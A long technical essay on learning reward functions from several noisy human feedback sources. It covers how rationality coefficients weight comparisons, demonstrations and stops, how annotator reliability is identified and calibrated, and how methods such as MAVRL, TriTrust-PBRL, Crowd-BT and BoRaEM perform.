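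This threshold depends on how much information B supplies. If B gave 10,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, it would supply as much information as A. Then, as long as B had no bias, no choice of β̂ values could make the pool worse than A alone. Overrating a source does the most harm when the source supplies many answers but little information.

### Other routes to dominance

A noisy source can also dominate the pooled reward without any obvious mistake in β̂, because a source's influence in the formula grows with n and with the size of the reward gaps.

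In the simplest case, the noisiest source dominates because it supplies the most answers. With β̂ = 1 for both sources, the pool's value falls as B's answers come in, reaches its lowest point of 36 at 800 answers, and then slowly recovers as the additional data averages out B's noise. It returns to 100, the value of A alone, only when B has given 8,000 answers. A project that buys a few thousand cheap labels to supplement a small set of careful ones could easily stop while the pool is still worth less than the careful labels alone.

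More data does not average out bias. Even with the correct β̂ for both sources, B has half the influence on the pooled reward at 10,000 answers and 91 per cent at 100,000. The rationality coefficient describes how randomly a source answers, so it does not correct for a large group of annotators who all want the wrong thing.

Long trajectories can also make a noisy source dominate. Ghosal and colleagues compare trajectories by their total reward, and many other reward-learning methods do the same. If one trajectory is better than another by the same amount at every step, making both four times as long makes the gap four times as large. The pull and the credited information both grow with the square of the gap, so each answer counts 16 times as much. This is appropriate if people become that much more accurate on longer trajectories. If they instead judge a trajectory's average quality, or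 mostly remember how it ended, a β̂ measured on short trajectories will be far too high for long ones. A source that judged long trajectories would then dominate one that judged short ones.

Some designs limit this effect. Baur and colleagues divide each clip's reward by its length in their simulated comparisons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* discounts later steps, which caps the gap.

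Demonstrations cause a similar problem, because most likelihoods treat each step as a separate choice. Under the same small-gap approximation, the information credited to a choice is β̂² times the variance of the options' rewards, with all options counted as equally likely. That variance is 0.25 for a comparison with a gap of 1, and about 0.19 for a step with four possible actions, one of them worth 1 more than the rest. A demonstration of 40 such steps therefore counts for as much as 30 such comparisons.

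This is reasonable if the demonstrator makes 40 separate decisions, each with its own chance of error. But someone who misreads the map may carry out the wrong plan competently, and the learner then counts one mistake 40 times. Treating the whole demonstration as a single choice, as Jeon and colleagues do, avoids multiplying by the number of steps, though the choice is then among trajectories whose total rewards may differ widely.

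Finally, designers often set the weights by hand, multiplying each feedback type's loss by a number w before adding the losses. In the approximation above, w and β̂ affect a source's share of the pull only through their product, so giving a noisy source ten times the loss weight changes its share as much as overestimating its β tenfold. Sampling one type more often during training has a similar effect. According to Baur and colleagues, a robotics system by Mehta and Losey (2024), which learns from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, fixes each type's influence through design choices of this kind. Anyone who sets both w and β̂ has to make sure that the two don't correct for the same thing twice.

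### Weighting by likelihood

With an exact Bayesian posterior, noise models could replace hand-set weights, as Baur and colleagues argue. In MAVRL, their method for learning from several feedback types, two other factors also affect how much weight each type gets.

The framework lets the learner fit noise parameters, but Baur and colleagues fixed them in their experiments. In the gridworlds, β was 5 for comparisons and 10 for demonstrations, and the learner used the same values that had generated the data. Fixing the amount of noise in the ratings works much like fixing β̂ at 1.

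The other is how the method adds up the likelihoods. Leaving out two regularising terms, the training objective is

$$\sum_{m} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D^{(m)}}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log p_m(y \mid r)\right]$$

where D⁽ᵐ⁾ is the data set for feedback type m. The first expectation is an average over that data set, whereas Bayes' theorem calls for a sum. Averaging divides each type's weight by its number of answers. In the gridworlds there was one demonstration, with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. Taken literally, the objective gives the demonstration 64 times as much weight relative to each comparison as the product of the likelihoods would, and 256 times as much relative to each stop.

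At every step, the training algorithm draws a small batch from each type and adds up the batches' losses. If the code averages the losses within each batch, the weights are those just described. If it sums them, each type is weighted by the number of examples in its batch. Neither method gives the Bayesian weights without a correction for the size of the data sets. The hyperparameter search could turn on importance weighting, which may be such a correction, but then the weights depend on the result of the search.

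Averaging can lose information even when every β̂ is correct, and it is harmed more by a small noisy source than by a large one. Suppose A now gives 1,000 comparisons with β = 1 and B gives only ten with β = 0.1. Averaging gives each of B's answers ten times the weight of one of A's, when it should have a tenth of the weight. The pool is then worth about 510 of A's comparisons, so including B's ten answers loses about half of the information in A's 1,000.

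Baur and colleagues also ran a test that shows which type of feedback has the most influence. They made the simulated feedback much noisier than the learner's settings assumed. Comparisons had a true β of 0.01 instead of the assumed 5, and the demonstration had a true β of 0.1 instead of the assumed 10. They also added noise to the ratings and made the simulated person much slower to stop the robot than assumed. The table gives the score of the resulting policy in three gridworlds, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is near-optimal.

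| Feedback the learner misjudged | Cliff | Sparse reward | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Comparisons | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| Demonstration | 38 | 50 | 73 |
| Ratings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stops | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| All four | 43 | 50 | 54 |

Misjudging the single demonstration did far more harm than misjudging the 64 comparisons, although the learner misjudged the comparisons by a larger factor. In the cliff and sparse-reward worlds, misjudging all four types was no worse than misjudging the demonstration alone. The averages come from only ten runs, with standard errors of 9 to 17 points for the demonstration, but a fall from 100 to 38 is too large to attribute to chance.

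One demonstration could outweigh so much other feedback for several possible reasons, which the test does not separate. It enters as one factor per step, and the averaging in the objective may multiply its weight again. The reward scales also differ. A gap of 1 in the total reward of two ten-step clips is 0.1 per step, which becomes 0.5 in the exponent when multiplied by β̂ = 5. A Q-value gap of 1 at a single step of the demonstration is multiplied by β̂ = 10 and becomes 10. Finally, if one of five actions is worth 1 more than the others, a demonstrator with β = 0.1 chooses it only 22 per cent of the time. Because the learner assumes β̂ = 10, it tries to fit a reward function that makes all those poor steps nearly optimal.

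Baur and colleagues' experiment also does not separate the effect of misjudging how noisy the data is from the effect of the noise itself. The noisy demonstration contained less information than the original, and the learner did not know how noisy it was in any run, so some of the loss might have happened even if the learner had known. They also tested only overconfident assumptions, so their results cannot show whether underestimating a reliable type of feedback does the damage that the derivation predicts.

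Knowing the noise levels did not guarantee that pooling would work well either. In another experiment, each combination of feedback types had the same budget of 64 pieces of feedback in the gridworlds, and the hyperparameter search set how the budget was divided. In the cliff world, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99, while all four types scored 62, with a standard error of 12. The search could have spent nearly the whole budget on demonstrations and ratings, but it did not find a division that worked as well, even though it evaluated each setting by the true reward the resulting policy earned, which a designer would not know in practice.

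### Combining separate reward models

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, took a different approach: they trained a separate reward model on each feedback type and combined the models' predictions afterwards. They used six types, all simulated:

- ratings from 1 to 10;
- comparisons between two clips;
- demonstrations, which the model learns to prefer to random behaviour;
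- corrections, which improve on an existing clip;
- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar states and actions;
- comparisons between two such groups.

The models for ratings and descriptions minimise the squared error of a predicted number, and the other four use a Bradley–Terry loss. These losses have no common unit. Metz and colleagues combine the models' predictions instead of their losses, so they don't have to weigh one kind of loss against the other. They still have to weight the predictions, and they tried two ways of doing so.

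The simpler way is a plain average, which ignores both the number of answers and their reliability. How much a noisy source affects the average depends on the scale of each model's output. Suppose a reward is fitted separately to each of the original sources, A with 100 comparisons and B with 1,000, using β̂ = 1. A's learned reward has about the right size, but B's is a tenth of that, because the model fits inconsistent answers as small differences in reward. B's preferences therefore have about 9 per cent of the influence in a plain average. This matches the correct share only because of the numbers in the example, but the smaller scale does protect against a noisy source.

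Rescaling the two learned rewards to the same spread before averaging removes that protection and gives B 50 per cent. Without rescaling, however, a model can dominate merely because its loss produces larger numbers. Baur and colleagues object that combining reward models after training requires reconciling their scales, and in their cliff world such averaging did much worse than joint inference.

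The other way was to give more weight to reward models whose predictions were more certain. Metz and colleagues measured certainty by training several versions of each reward model and checking how closely their predictions agreed. This can detect when a model has been trained on too little data, but it is a poor measure of a source's reliability, because versions trained on the same large set of biased answers may all predict the same wrong reward. More data from a noisy source also makes the predictions agree more closely, so here too a source can gain weight by supplying more data.

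The combined reward matched the best single feedback type on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. Preliminary experiments suggested that combining a selection of types worked better than combining all six. Metz and colleagues suspect that their certainty estimates were poorly calibrated.

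They also tested each feedback type separately under added noise, and the same nominal noise level affected the types very differently. (They write the noise level as β, but in their paper a larger β means more noise.) The rewards learned from descriptions stayed closest to the true reward, while those learned from ratings and comparisons deteriorated more. Equal weights are therefore hard to justify even when every source has the same nominal noise level.

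I think joint inference is the better starting point because it can at least account for each source's reliability and number of answers. Separate models have one practical advantage, since a designer can inspect each learned reward and notice that one disagrees with all the others before it affects the pool.

### Noisy annotators in a walking task

In the experiments with MAVRL and with separate reward models, the sources were feedback types. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), the sources are annotators. The paper's method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a trust value for each annotator along with the reward. The trust value corresponds to β̂ and can be negative for an anti-aligned annotator.

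One experiment used five simulated annotators for Walker-Walk, a task in which a two-legged robot learns to walk. Two annotators were reliable (β = 1), two answered at random (β = 0), and one was anti-aligned (β = −1). Each annotator compared different pairs of clips, so the learner could not compare different annotators' answers to the same question.

The trust value enters the likelihood in the same way as β̂, so an annotator's influence on the reward is proportional to it. Hosseini and colleagues divide all the trust values by the largest one so that the reward isn't learned too slowly at the start, when the raw values are tiny. But this also gives every annotator an initial trust of 1. With this version of the method, the robot's return levelled off near 550, which they attribute to the two random annotators influencing the reward as much as the reliable ones.

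The full method also weights each annotator's loss in proportion to the magnitude of their trust value, so their influence depends on the square of that value. An annotator whose trust has fallen to 0.3 has 9 per cent of the influence of a fully trusted one, instead of 30 per cent. With this change, the return reached about 950 and stayed there.

By the derivation above, the extra weight should be unnecessary once the trust values are right, since the best weight for an answer is proportional to β, not to its square. But while the learner is still learning whom to trust, it overestimates the random annotators, and squaring lowers their weights sooner relative to those of trusted sources. Squaring loses little when the doubtful sources provide little information. For A and B with correct β̂ values, it would reduce the value of the pool from 110 to 102. If B had a β of 0.5, the value would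 fall from 350 to about 312, a loss of 11 per cent.

The experiment fits the prediction that noisy sources do harm when their weights are too high, but it covers only one task and one mix of simulated annotators. Strictly, the random annotators pushed equally hard only at the start of training, before the trust values separated. Hosseini and colleagues infer from the low return that this push caused the plateau. A run with the true β values fixed from the start would have tested that explanation more directly.

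## What can feedback reveal about its own reliability?

The right weights depend on each source's true β, which a learner can't observe directly because it sees only choices, and these depend on the product of β and the reward gap. Suppose Mara, an annotator, picks clip A over clip B 73 per cent of the time. The log-odds are about 1, so her β times the gap is about 1. Her β could be 1 and the gap 1, or her β could be 0.1 and the gap 10. Asking her to compare the same two clips many more times would measure the product more precisely but wouldn't separate its two factors.

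To see why, suppose a person adds a random error to the reward of each option and picks the option with the highest total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, this gives the Boltzmann rule, and β is 1 divided by the scale of the errors. Multiplying the rewards and the errors by the same positive number leaves every choice unchanged, so someone who sees only the choices can't tell small errors on a small reward gap from large errors on a large one. Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, assumes errors of this kind and estimates their scale together with a person's utility function. Any such method needs a convention for the size of the utilities.

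New questions don't remove the ambiguity. If Mara also picks B over C with log-odds of 2, the gap between B and C must be twice the gap between A and B, but her answers still don't determine the size of either gap or her β.

Demonstrations have the same ambiguity if the Q-values scale with the rewards, as they do in the model by Baur and colleagues. The formula that Ghosal and colleagues give also includes a bonus for unpredictable later actions. The size of this bonus does not depend on β, so doubling β and halving the rewards changes the predicted behaviour. A learner could in principle use that change to estimate β from demonstrations alone, but the estimate would be only as good as the assumption that people plan with such a bonus.

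A convention, such as setting the length of the gridworld's reward vectors to 1, makes it possible to report a number for β but adds no information about the person.

### Ratios between annotators

Two annotators who share a reward function reveal more than one. Suppose Tom compares the same two clips as Mara and picks the better one 62 per cent of the time. The gap is the same for both of them, so it cancels when we divide one set of log-odds by the other:

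$$\frac{\beta_{\text{Mara}}}{\beta_{\text{Tom}}} = \frac{\log(0.73/0.27)}{\log(0.62/0.38)} \approx \frac{0.99}{0.49} \approx 2$$

Their coefficients could be 1 and 0.5, or 10 and 5, but Mara's is twice Tom's either way.

The ratio is most of what a learner needs to pool feedback, unless it has to weigh the learned reward against something with a fixed scale, such as the cost of fuel.

Measuring the ratio takes a lot of data, however. With 1,000 independent answers from each annotator, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 2.8. With 100 answers each, it runs from about 0.9 to 12, so the data would not even settle which of them is more reliable. (In practice the answers would have to come from many different pairs, because a person who sees the same two clips a hundred times will mostly repeat the first answer.)

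*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) uses this cancellation to jointly estimate the utilities of the options and the ratios between the trainers' coefficients, without calibration data. It also analyses how assuming equal rationality distorts the utilities, and reports better performance when trainers advise an agent on its actions and the agent uses the learned utilities as rewards.

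The method relies on all the trainers having the same utilities. If Tom cares half as much as Mara about the difference between the clips, he will give the answers above with the same β as hers. His choices on this one pair can't show whether he is careless or nearly indifferent.

### When annotators label different pairs

Hosseini and colleagues prove a general version of this result for comparisons, in a paper first released in January 2026 and since revised. They write α for an annotator's trust value. The theorem has two conditions, and both leave out annotators whose trust is zero:

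- **Connected trajectories:** a chain of labelled pairs links every trajectory to every other one.
- **Connected annotators:** two annotators count as linked if both labelled the same pair and its two trajectories differ in reward. A chain of such links must join all the annotators.

Suppose two sets of rewards and trust values, (R, α) and (R′, α′), predict the same probability for every answer. Under these conditions they can differ only by a shift and a common scale:

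$$R'(\tau) = a\,R(\tau) + b, \qquad \alpha_k' = \frac{\alpha_k}{a}, \qquad a \neq 0$$

The proof extends the argument about Mara and Tom. Only the product of trust and gap affects the answers, so for each annotator, the gaps under R′ must be a fixed multiple of the gaps under R. If two annotators share a pair, their multiples must be equal, and because the chain of annotators links everyone, all annotators have the same multiple. Adding up gaps along the chain of trajectories then gives the formula for the rewards.

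Their method divides by the largest trust value, which fixes the scale and leaves a equal to 1 or −1, so the learner still has to choose between the reward function and its negative. The shift b doesn't affect comparisons because it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another.

The theorem concerns what unlimited data could show, and without its conditions even unlimited data may not reveal the annotators' relative reliability. Suppose Mara compares only clips A and B, and Tom compares only clips C and D. She picks A 73 per cent of the time and he picks C 62 per cent of the time. She may be twice as reliable as he is, or they may be equally reliable and his comparison may be harder. If Tom compares B with C instead, the comparisons link all the clips, but the learner still can't compare the two annotators' reliability.

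Sharing a pair is enough to compare two people's coefficients, but it isn't strictly necessary. Suppose Mara picks A over B with log-odds of 1, and B over C with log-odds of 1. Under the Boltzmann rule, she would pick A over C with log-odds of 2. If Tom compares only A with C, and picks A with log-odds of 1, then Mara's coefficient is twice his, even though they saw no pair in common.

Overlap is even less important when the reward function is simple. If the reward is a weighted sum of four colour values, as in the gridworld, enough varied answers from one annotator determine β times the vector of colour values. Two annotators therefore give two vectors that point in the same direction, and the ratio of their lengths is the ratio of the coefficients. Overlap matters more with a large neural network, which may be flexible enough to scale up the rewards of Mara's clips and scale down those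 of Tom's without changing any predicted answer.

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover the walking task described earlier, in which the annotators labelled separate pairs. All the annotators' answers train the same network, so fitting one person's answers also changes the predictions for everyone else's clips. How much information passes between annotators this way depends on the network and the data.

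They also tested separate pairs in a simpler simulation, where the reward function had 16 unknown numbers. Each annotator compared 256 pairs from a private block of trajectories. Three annotators were reliable and one answered at random. Over 200 runs, the learned trust averaged about 0.88 for the reliable annotators and close to 0 for the random one. So separate pairs can be enough when the reward function is simple, though telling a reliable annotator from a random one is easier than measuring a ratio of 2 to 1.

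### Ratios between feedback types

The same reasoning applies to a person who gives both comparisons and stop signals, since the reward function is the same for both. But the ratio between the coefficients for the two feedback types also depends on how the learner grounds each type, meaning which behaviours it takes each option to represent.

In the earlier plan, the steps are worth +1, −2 and −2. Suppose a person stops the robot after the first step 87 per cent of the time. In the likelihood that Ghosal and colleagues use, the person chooses among three stopping times, which gives a β of 1. In the version by Jeon and colleagues, the person either switches the robot off, for a total of 1 if standing still earns nothing, or lets it finish, for a total of −3, which gives a β of about 0.47. The choice of model therefore determines whether this person's stops are estimated to be as reliable as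 their comparisons or about half as reliable.

Adding 1 to the reward of every step doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but it does affect stops, because a longer trajectory collects the extra reward more often. The plan's steps become worth +2, −1 and −1, the gaps between stopping times halve, and β has to double to 2 to account for the same behaviour. Equal-length comparisons can't determine this constant, so a reward function learned from them isn't enough to determine the β for stops.

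Normalisation has a similar effect when it differs between feedback types. Suppose a person is right 73 per cent of the time about two ten-step clips whose total rewards differ by 1. Their β for comparisons is 1 if the learner uses total reward and 10 if it uses the average reward per step. If their β for demonstrations is 0.5, their comparisons look twice as reliable as their demonstrations in the first case and 20 times as reliable in the second. Both ratios are correct, but it would be a mistake to copy a β from a paper that uses totals into a system that uses averages. Rescaling the whole reward function changes every β by the same factor, so the ratios stay the same.

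### What behaviour alone cannot show

So far the only question has been the value of β, with the Boltzmann rule taken for granted. Without that rule, even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour leaves their preferences open, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed. (The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2018.)

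One model describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour.

Suppose someone always takes route A. At least three explanations fit:

- they prefer A and choose well;
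- they prefer B and always choose the worse route;
- they don't care about the routes and take A out of habit.

Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because similar explanations fit whatever they do in them. The learner can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either, because for any policy, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

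Preferring the simplest explanation cannot separate a sensible account of what someone wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the three explanations in the list contain little else, so they are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward function produces the opposite account but adds almost nothing to the program's length.

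They argue that a realistic account has to be longer because it must also specify how strong each bias is. For example, showing people an irrelevant number changes how much they will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and the account has to include such differences. This last step is informal, and they label its conclusion a conjecture. The formal results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

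They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and can't be learned from observation. The Boltzmann model makes such an assumption by allowing only planners whose chance of making each choice depends on the rewards and a single number, β. Requiring β to be positive rules out a person who systematically prefers the worse route. Habit corresponds to β = 0, which predicts random choice, so within the model it can't explain why someone always takes A. Only the ambiguity about scale remains.

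Data can still count against the Boltzmann model. For instance, the model implies that the log-odds of choosing A over B and of choosing B over C add up to the log-odds of choosing A over C, and a learner can check this. But passing the check would not prove that the inferred reward function is what the person wants, because other combinations of planner and reward function would pass it too.

Additional sources can reduce the ambiguity if the observer has a model of how they plan. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition, necessary and sufficient in small discrete environments, under which the behavior of experts with different discount rates or surroundings determines the reward function up to a constant. Such results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's because theirs concern an observer who knows nothing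 about the planner.

### Calibration with a known reward

To measure β on a definite scale, someone has to supply information from outside the feedback. Ghosal and colleagues do this by telling a person which reward function to pursue. The learner then knows the gaps, so only β is unknown, and it picks the value that makes the person's choices most probable:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_i \log P(c_i \mid r', \beta)$$

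Here r′ is the known reward function and cᵢ is the person's i-th choice. At the best value, the person's expected total reward under the model equals the total they collected. If a person answers 20 comparisons with a reward gap of 1 and gets 15 right, β̂ is log(15/5), or about 1.1.

In the simulations, the researchers asked for five pieces of each type of feedback on each of four randomly chosen reward functions, or 20 per type. The mean error in the fitted β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops.

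The mean error of 0.06 for comparisons is surprisingly small. In the example with 15 right answers, the standard error of β̂ is about 0.5. Even if all 20 comparisons had the most informative gap for measuring β, which is about 2.4/β, the standard error would be about a third of β. A mean error of 0.06 is therefore plausible when β is about 0.2 or less. For β = 1, it is smaller than 20 answers would normally allow, unless the fitting procedure searched only a narrow range of values. The averages therefore don't show that 20 comparisons can measure every β to within 0.06.

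A cruder estimate may be good enough for pooling, since in the earlier example a noisy source did net harm only when the learner overestimated its β by more than a factor of about two. The choice of calibration questions matters more. If β = 1 and every gap is 5, the person has an 87 per cent chance of getting all 20 right, which would make the fitted β̂ infinite. The standard error is more than four times β if β = 0.1 and every gap is 1. Because the designer doesn't know β in advance, the questions should range from very easy to hard.

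### Questions with known answers

Crowdsourcing projects often use a cheaper version of calibration. The organisers mix in questions whose answers they already know and check how often each worker gets those right.

When a question has a known answer, the organisers know which option is better, but not by how much. If a worker is right 90 per cent of the time, β times the reward gap is about 2.2, but the gap is still unknown. The organisers can therefore learn whether a worker tends to choose the better option. If all workers answer the same questions, the organisers can also work out the ratios between workers' β values, but not the absolute scale. Calibration with a full reward function fixes that scale because the function specifies the size of every gap.

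Test questions, whose answers the organisers already know, tend to be the easiest ones. They can catch someone who clicks at random, but they barely distinguish a careful worker from an average one, since both get nearly everything right. Workers who recognise the test questions may also take more care over them than over the rest. When people are asked which of two poems they prefer, there may be no right answer to check.

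### Calibrating each person's habits

β measures how often someone goes wrong but not in which direction. MIND MELD, a system for teaching robots by correcting them, uses calibration to learn about the direction as well. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, introduced the method, and Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), in *MIND MELD*, developed it further.

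In this kind of teaching, the robot acts and the person supplies the action it should have taken. People do this differently. When a car is making a wrong turn, one person may swing the wheel too far the other way while another hardly moves it. MIND MELD summarises each person's style in a short list of numbers, called an embedding. A neural network uses the embedding to turn the person's corrections into estimates of the right ones. Training the network requires examples for which the right correction is known.

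Suppose someone always turns the wheel half as far as needed. A learner that fits only β would treat the corrections as poor and give them little weight, whereas a learned mapping could double them and use all the information they contain. The mapping has many more parameters than β, though, so it needs calibration data from many people before it can interpret a new person's habits.

The follow-up, *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), also uses what the robot learns about a person's demonstrations to teach that person to give better ones. This teaching is meant to make the source more reliable, which reweighting its feedback cannot do.

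### Does a measured β carry over?

Ghosal and colleagues recognise that their procedure assumes researchers can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. They chose it as a simple way to study the value of a good β̂. They cite MIND MELD's driving simulator as a setting where this type of calibration worked.

It is easy to tell people which colours are worth the most in a gridworld, but hard to have them judge essays as though they valued brevity exactly twice as much as accuracy. The measured β could then be too low, because people may forget or misunderstand the assigned values and make mistakes they would never make about their own preferences. It could also be too high, because assigned values may let people calculate an answer they would otherwise have to judge. In the user study, for example, people could work out the better trajectory by adding up the times shown on the screen,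 but they have no such display for their own preferences.

Even an accurate β may apply only to the task on which researchers measured it. The simulations of biased people tested transfer only between reward functions in the same gridworld, and even there β̂ varied for optimistic people. The user study also used only one gridworld and one set of controls, so its results don't establish whether a β measured there would hold for a different robot.

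The scale of the rewards also makes transfer harder, because tasks can differ in difficulty even when every reward vector has length 1. A reward function that gives 0.5 to each of the four colours makes any two equally long routes worth the same, while one that gives 1 to a single colour and 0 to the rest can produce large gaps between them. If people's accuracy depends on how different the options look compared with others they have seen, no single β will fit both tasks.

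Ratios between coefficients may carry over better than absolute values, because a change that makes every question harder could lower all the coefficients by a similar factor. That is more plausible for two annotators answering the same kind of question than for demonstrations and comparisons, since a new joystick can make demonstrations harder without affecting comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues mention the alternative of fitting β̂ to feedback about the unknown reward function itself, averaging over the reward functions the person might have.

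## How are reward and reliability learned together?

Many projects have neither a known reward function nor test questions with agreed answers, so they have to estimate both the rewards and each annotator's reliability from the annotators' answers alone. The usual method alternates between the two estimates. It ranks the options using everyone's answers, scores each annotator by how well their answers fit the ranking, and then ranks the options again, giving more weight to annotators who scored higher.

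### Two models of an unreliable annotator

Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced the model known as Crowd-BT in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013). It starts from the answer that the Bradley–Terry model would give. An annotator reports that answer with a fixed probability q and the opposite answer the rest of the time:

$$P(A \succ B) = q\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

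Here Δ is the reward gap between A and B, and σ(x) is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In the scaled model, which is the Boltzmann rule for comparisons, the probability is σ(βΔ) instead. A source that answers at random has q = ½ in Crowd-BT and β = 0 in the scaled model.

The two models can predict the same error rate on hard questions but different error rates on easy ones. For example, an annotator with q = 0.8 and one with β = 0.57 have the same error rate when the reward gap is 1.

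| Reward gap | Mistakes under Crowd-BT, q = 0.8 | Mistakes under the scaled model, β = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.3% |

Crowd-BT suits someone who sometimes clicks the wrong button, however obvious the answer is. The scaled model suits someone who has trouble seeing small differences but never misses a large one. (The correction for random answers in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* is Crowd-BT with q = 0.95 for everybody.)

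The choice affects how far one wrong answer can skew the estimate. With q = 0.8, no single answer can change the odds between two reward functions by more than a factor of 4. With β = 0.57, an answer can change them by a factor of about 300 if one reward function puts A ahead by 10 and the other puts B ahead by 10.

It also affects whether a reliability estimate carries over from easy questions to hard ones. Suppose an annotator's judgments follow β = 1, but they click the wrong button one time in ten. On questions with a gap of 5, they are right 89 per cent of the time, so fitting the scaled model to those answers gives β = 0.43. With that value, the model predicts that they will be right 61 per cent of the time at a gap of 1, but they are actually right 68 per cent of the time.

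### BoRaEM, step by step

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* fits the scaled model with an algorithm called BoRaEM, which learns one reward for each item on a fixed list, such as a set of photographs, and one β for each annotator. Because of the logistic function, there is usually no formula for the best β, even when the rewards are held fixed.

BoRaEM gets round the problem with a mathematical device, the Pólya-Gamma variable. Write x for an annotator's β times the reward gap between the item they chose and the item they rejected. Then

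$$\sigma(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{x/2}\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega x^2/2}\,p(\omega)\,d\omega$$

where ω is an unobserved positive number attached to each answer, and p(ω) is its Pólya-Gamma distribution. The number ω describes nothing about the annotator. It is useful because, if we knew it, the log-likelihood of the answer would be x/2 − ωx²/2 plus a constant. This is a parabola, and the peak of a parabola has a simple formula.

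**The expectation step** replaces each unknown ω with its average value κ, given the current rewards and coefficients:

$$\kappa = \frac{\tanh(x/2)}{2x}, \qquad \kappa = \tfrac14 \text{ when } x = 0$$

**The β update** then finds the peak for each annotator while holding the rewards fixed:

$$\beta \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

The sums cover that annotator's answers, and dᵢ is the gap between the two items' current rewards, positive if the annotator chose the item with the higher reward and negative if not.

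For example, if an annotator agrees with the current ranking on 8 of 10 pairs, all with a gap of 1, the numerator of the update is 8 − 2 = 6. At the starting value β = 0, every κ is 0.25, so the first update gives β = 6/(2 × 2.5) = 1.2. At β = 1.2, every κ falls to 0.224, and the next update gives 1.34. Further updates converge to log(8/2) = 1.386. For an annotator who agrees on 5 of the 10 pairs, the first update gives β = 0 because the signed gaps cancel.

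These are the values that calibration feedback would give if the current rewards were known to be true. (The model restricts β to values between −1 and 1, but nothing in the update enforces this.)

**The reward update** holds the coefficients fixed and solves a set of linear equations, one per item. With only two items, X and Y, the solution for the gap between them is

$$\text{gap} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \beta_{s_i}\, y_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i\, \beta_{s_i}^2}$$

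where yᵢ is 1 if answer i favours X and −1 if it favours Y, and β with the subscript sᵢ belongs to the annotator who gave it. Suppose Mara has β = 1 and picks X in 6 of 8 comparisons, while Tom has β = 0.5 and picks Y in 3 of 4. If the gap starts at zero, the top of the fraction is 4 − 1 = 3, the bottom is 4.5, and the new gap is 0.67. This step gives the same weights as the pooled estimate for small gaps derived earlier.

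BoRaEM alternates between the two updates several times before it recalculates κ. It then centres the rewards on zero, scales them to a root-mean-square of 1, and rescales the coefficients to match, because the scale is otherwise arbitrary.

The rewards have to be updated before β at the start. Every reward begins at 0 and every β at 0.8. The published pseudocode updates β first, but with all the gaps between rewards at zero, this would leave every β at zero or undefined, and the rewards could not change. Because every β starts at the same value, the first ranking is a vote in which every source counts equally.

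### What the convergence results guarantee

Each round of BoRaEM raises the likelihood of the answers or leaves it unchanged, and the estimates approach a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the fit. This point is not guaranteed to be the best fit or to match the true rewards. For example, setting every reward and every β to zero also gives a stationary point.

The paper's theorem aims higher. It says that any local optimum of the combined β and reward updates lies close to the best solution for that round. (It does not cover the algorithm as a whole.) But its conditions are very narrow:

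- All rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Even an annotator with β = 1 would then pick the best item over the worst only 55 per cent of the time, and the algorithm as implemented gives the rewards a typical size of 1.
- No annotator's comparisons form a loop. Someone who has compared A with B and B with C may not compare A with C.
- The comparisons preserve the size of certain matrices to within half a per cent. This requires each annotator to compare all pairs of items about equally often, which creates loops as soon as there are three items.

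The last two conditions therefore contradict each other for any list of three or more items. The evidence that BoRaEM finds good rewards has to come from experiments.

### BoRaEM on simulated and real crowds

In the main simulations, each annotator's β came from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. With 100 items and 500 annotators, methods that ignored reliability ranked the items poorly whether they had 2,000 comparisons or 100,000. BoRaEM and Crowd-BT did much better, and BoRaEM outperformed Crowd-BT when there were fewer than about 4,000 comparisons, or eight per annotator.

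This crowd is unusually hard for a method that weights everyone equally, because half the annotators tend to prefer the worse item. When β ranged from 0 to 1 instead, the methods that ignored reliability did better than BoRaEM and Crowd-BT on sparse data, because estimating 500 extra numbers, each from a few answers, added more noise than it removed.

In the main simulations, β is spread evenly around zero, so the answers alone cannot show which of two opposite rankings is right. But scores stay high across ten random seeds, which suggests that something other than the answers determined the direction of the ranking.

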